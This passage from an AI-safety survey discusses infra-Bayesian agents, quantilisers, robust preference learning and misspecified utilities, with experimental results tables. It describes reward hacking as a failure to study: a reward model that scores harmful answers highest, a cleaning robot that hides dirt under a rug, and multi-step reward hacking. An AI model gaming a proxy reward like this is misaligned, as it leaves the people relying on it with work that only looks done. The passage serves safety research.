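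A more ambitious goal is to do nearly as well as the best strategy in hindsight, whatever the world is like. Learning theorists routinely achieve this for prediction, but when actions have lasting effects, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Appel and Kosoy avoid this exponential growth by settling for a weaker guarantee.

Updating such a hypothesis takes some care. In an example from the 2020 introduction, an agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whichever side comes up, which earns at least 0.5 on average in either world. Yet once the coin has landed heads, each answer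 earns 0 in one of the worlds, so both answers look equally bad.

To stick to its plan, the agent has to remember what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. This adds 0.5 to the value of the first world and 0.25 to the value of the second. The worst-case value is then 0.25 for saying "heads" and 0.5 for saying "tails". Infra-Bayesian updating keeps a record of what the agent would have earned in every branch that an observation rules out.

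The main practical obstacle is computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient learning algorithm for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear. It also shows that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them are unlikely to exist.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent. It chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better machine also occasionally cost the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assumed the worse of "safe" and "risky", while the Bayesian agents gave the risky worlds a probability:

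| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most disasters without knowing how common risky worlds were, but its caution led it to play the worse machine in mostly safe worlds. The Bayesian agent that did badly included the risky world among its hypotheses but gave it too low a probability. The experiment therefore tests a wrong prior, and provides little evidence about what happens when the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses.

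Assuming the worst can also stop an agent from learning from what it observes. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, an unknown mechanism resets two machines' chances of paying out every round, the first between 30% and 70% and the second between 40% and 80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second, even if the first keeps paying more. This makes sense if an opponent controls the machines, but if nobody does, the agent needlessly misses those higher payouts.

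### Choosing from ordinary actions

Quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit how hard an agent optimises. The designer supplies a base distribution $P$ over actions, such as one based on what people ordinarily do. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to $P$. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed formula, in which the agent chooses each action $a$ above the cut-off with probability $P(a)/q$.

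No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was, and the expected amount of any kind of harm is at most $1/q$ times what $P$ would cause. Consider again the language model that gives good answers 10% of the time and harmful ones 0.1% of the time, with a reward model that scores the harmful ones highest. These are the results of quantilising its answers:

| Fraction $q$ | Good answers | Harmful answers | Average true reward |
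|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 1% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | −0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 100% | −10 |

A quantiliser with $q$ at 10% does much better than any of the KL penalties tried earlier, the best of which achieved 0.17. The penalties reward a higher score without limit, while the quantiliser treats everything above its cut-off alike. But a smaller $q$ does very badly here. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a similar agent and leaves open how the agent could set its own cut-off.

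The guarantee also weakens with repetition. Over 100 independent answers, the original model has a 10% chance of giving at least one harmful answer, while the quantiliser with $q$ at 10% has a 63% chance. The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trustworthy one would come from.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting the amount of optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it weakens all of an agent's planning. It describes a more promising approach, which is to limit how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. It cites experiments in which language model agents trained this way, with feedback approving their steps, avoided forms of multi-step reward hacking.

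### When behaviour fits no hypothesis

An observer inferring preferences faces the same choice between trusting its models and allowing that all of them are wrong. The robot arm that Bobu and colleagues tested considered only how close a person wanted it to be to the table. When the person pushed it towards the table, it learned this preference correctly. When the person instead turned the robot's hand to keep a mug upright, the standard method treated this as information about the table, and the arm's behaviour swung back and forth. With a method that estimated how well its hypotheses explained each push, the robot learned much less from the turn. This misled it less about the table, but it still didn't learn to keep the mug upright.

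Viano and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, consider a learner whose actions have different effects from those of the expert it watches, as when a heavy robot learns from a light one. They bound the resulting loss in terms of the distance between the learner's and the expert's transition probabilities. In their method, the learner practises against an opponent that can interfere with its actions, much like Hansen and Sargent's adversary. In tests, the method's performance was more stable than the standard method's. The designer must choose the opponent's strength, which is the same problem as choosing $\lambda$.

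### When the utility is wrong

Planning for the worst case does not correct a wrong objective. The assistant that maximises walks scores a point for each walk whether or not the café is open, so pessimism about the café does not change its plans.

Caution about errors in a world model can even make a bad proxy reward more harmful. Osei's cleaning robot earned the same reward for hiding dirt under a rug as for taking it to the bin. The trip to the bin is longer and can go wrong in more ways, so a robot designed to guard against errors in its world model would have a stronger reason to hide the dirt.

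The agent could also plan for the worst case among plausible utilities, as in inverse reward design, where the agent assumes the worst plausible reward for lava. This works only if the set of plausible utilities includes the true one but not its exact opposite, since no policy can do well under both. Designers therefore still have to assume something about what people want.

A quantiliser's guarantee holds even when its utility function is wrong, because the guarantee depends on the base distribution and not on how the agent ranks actions. If people rarely cause some harm, the agent will cause it at most $1/q$ times as often as they do, even if the objective omits it.
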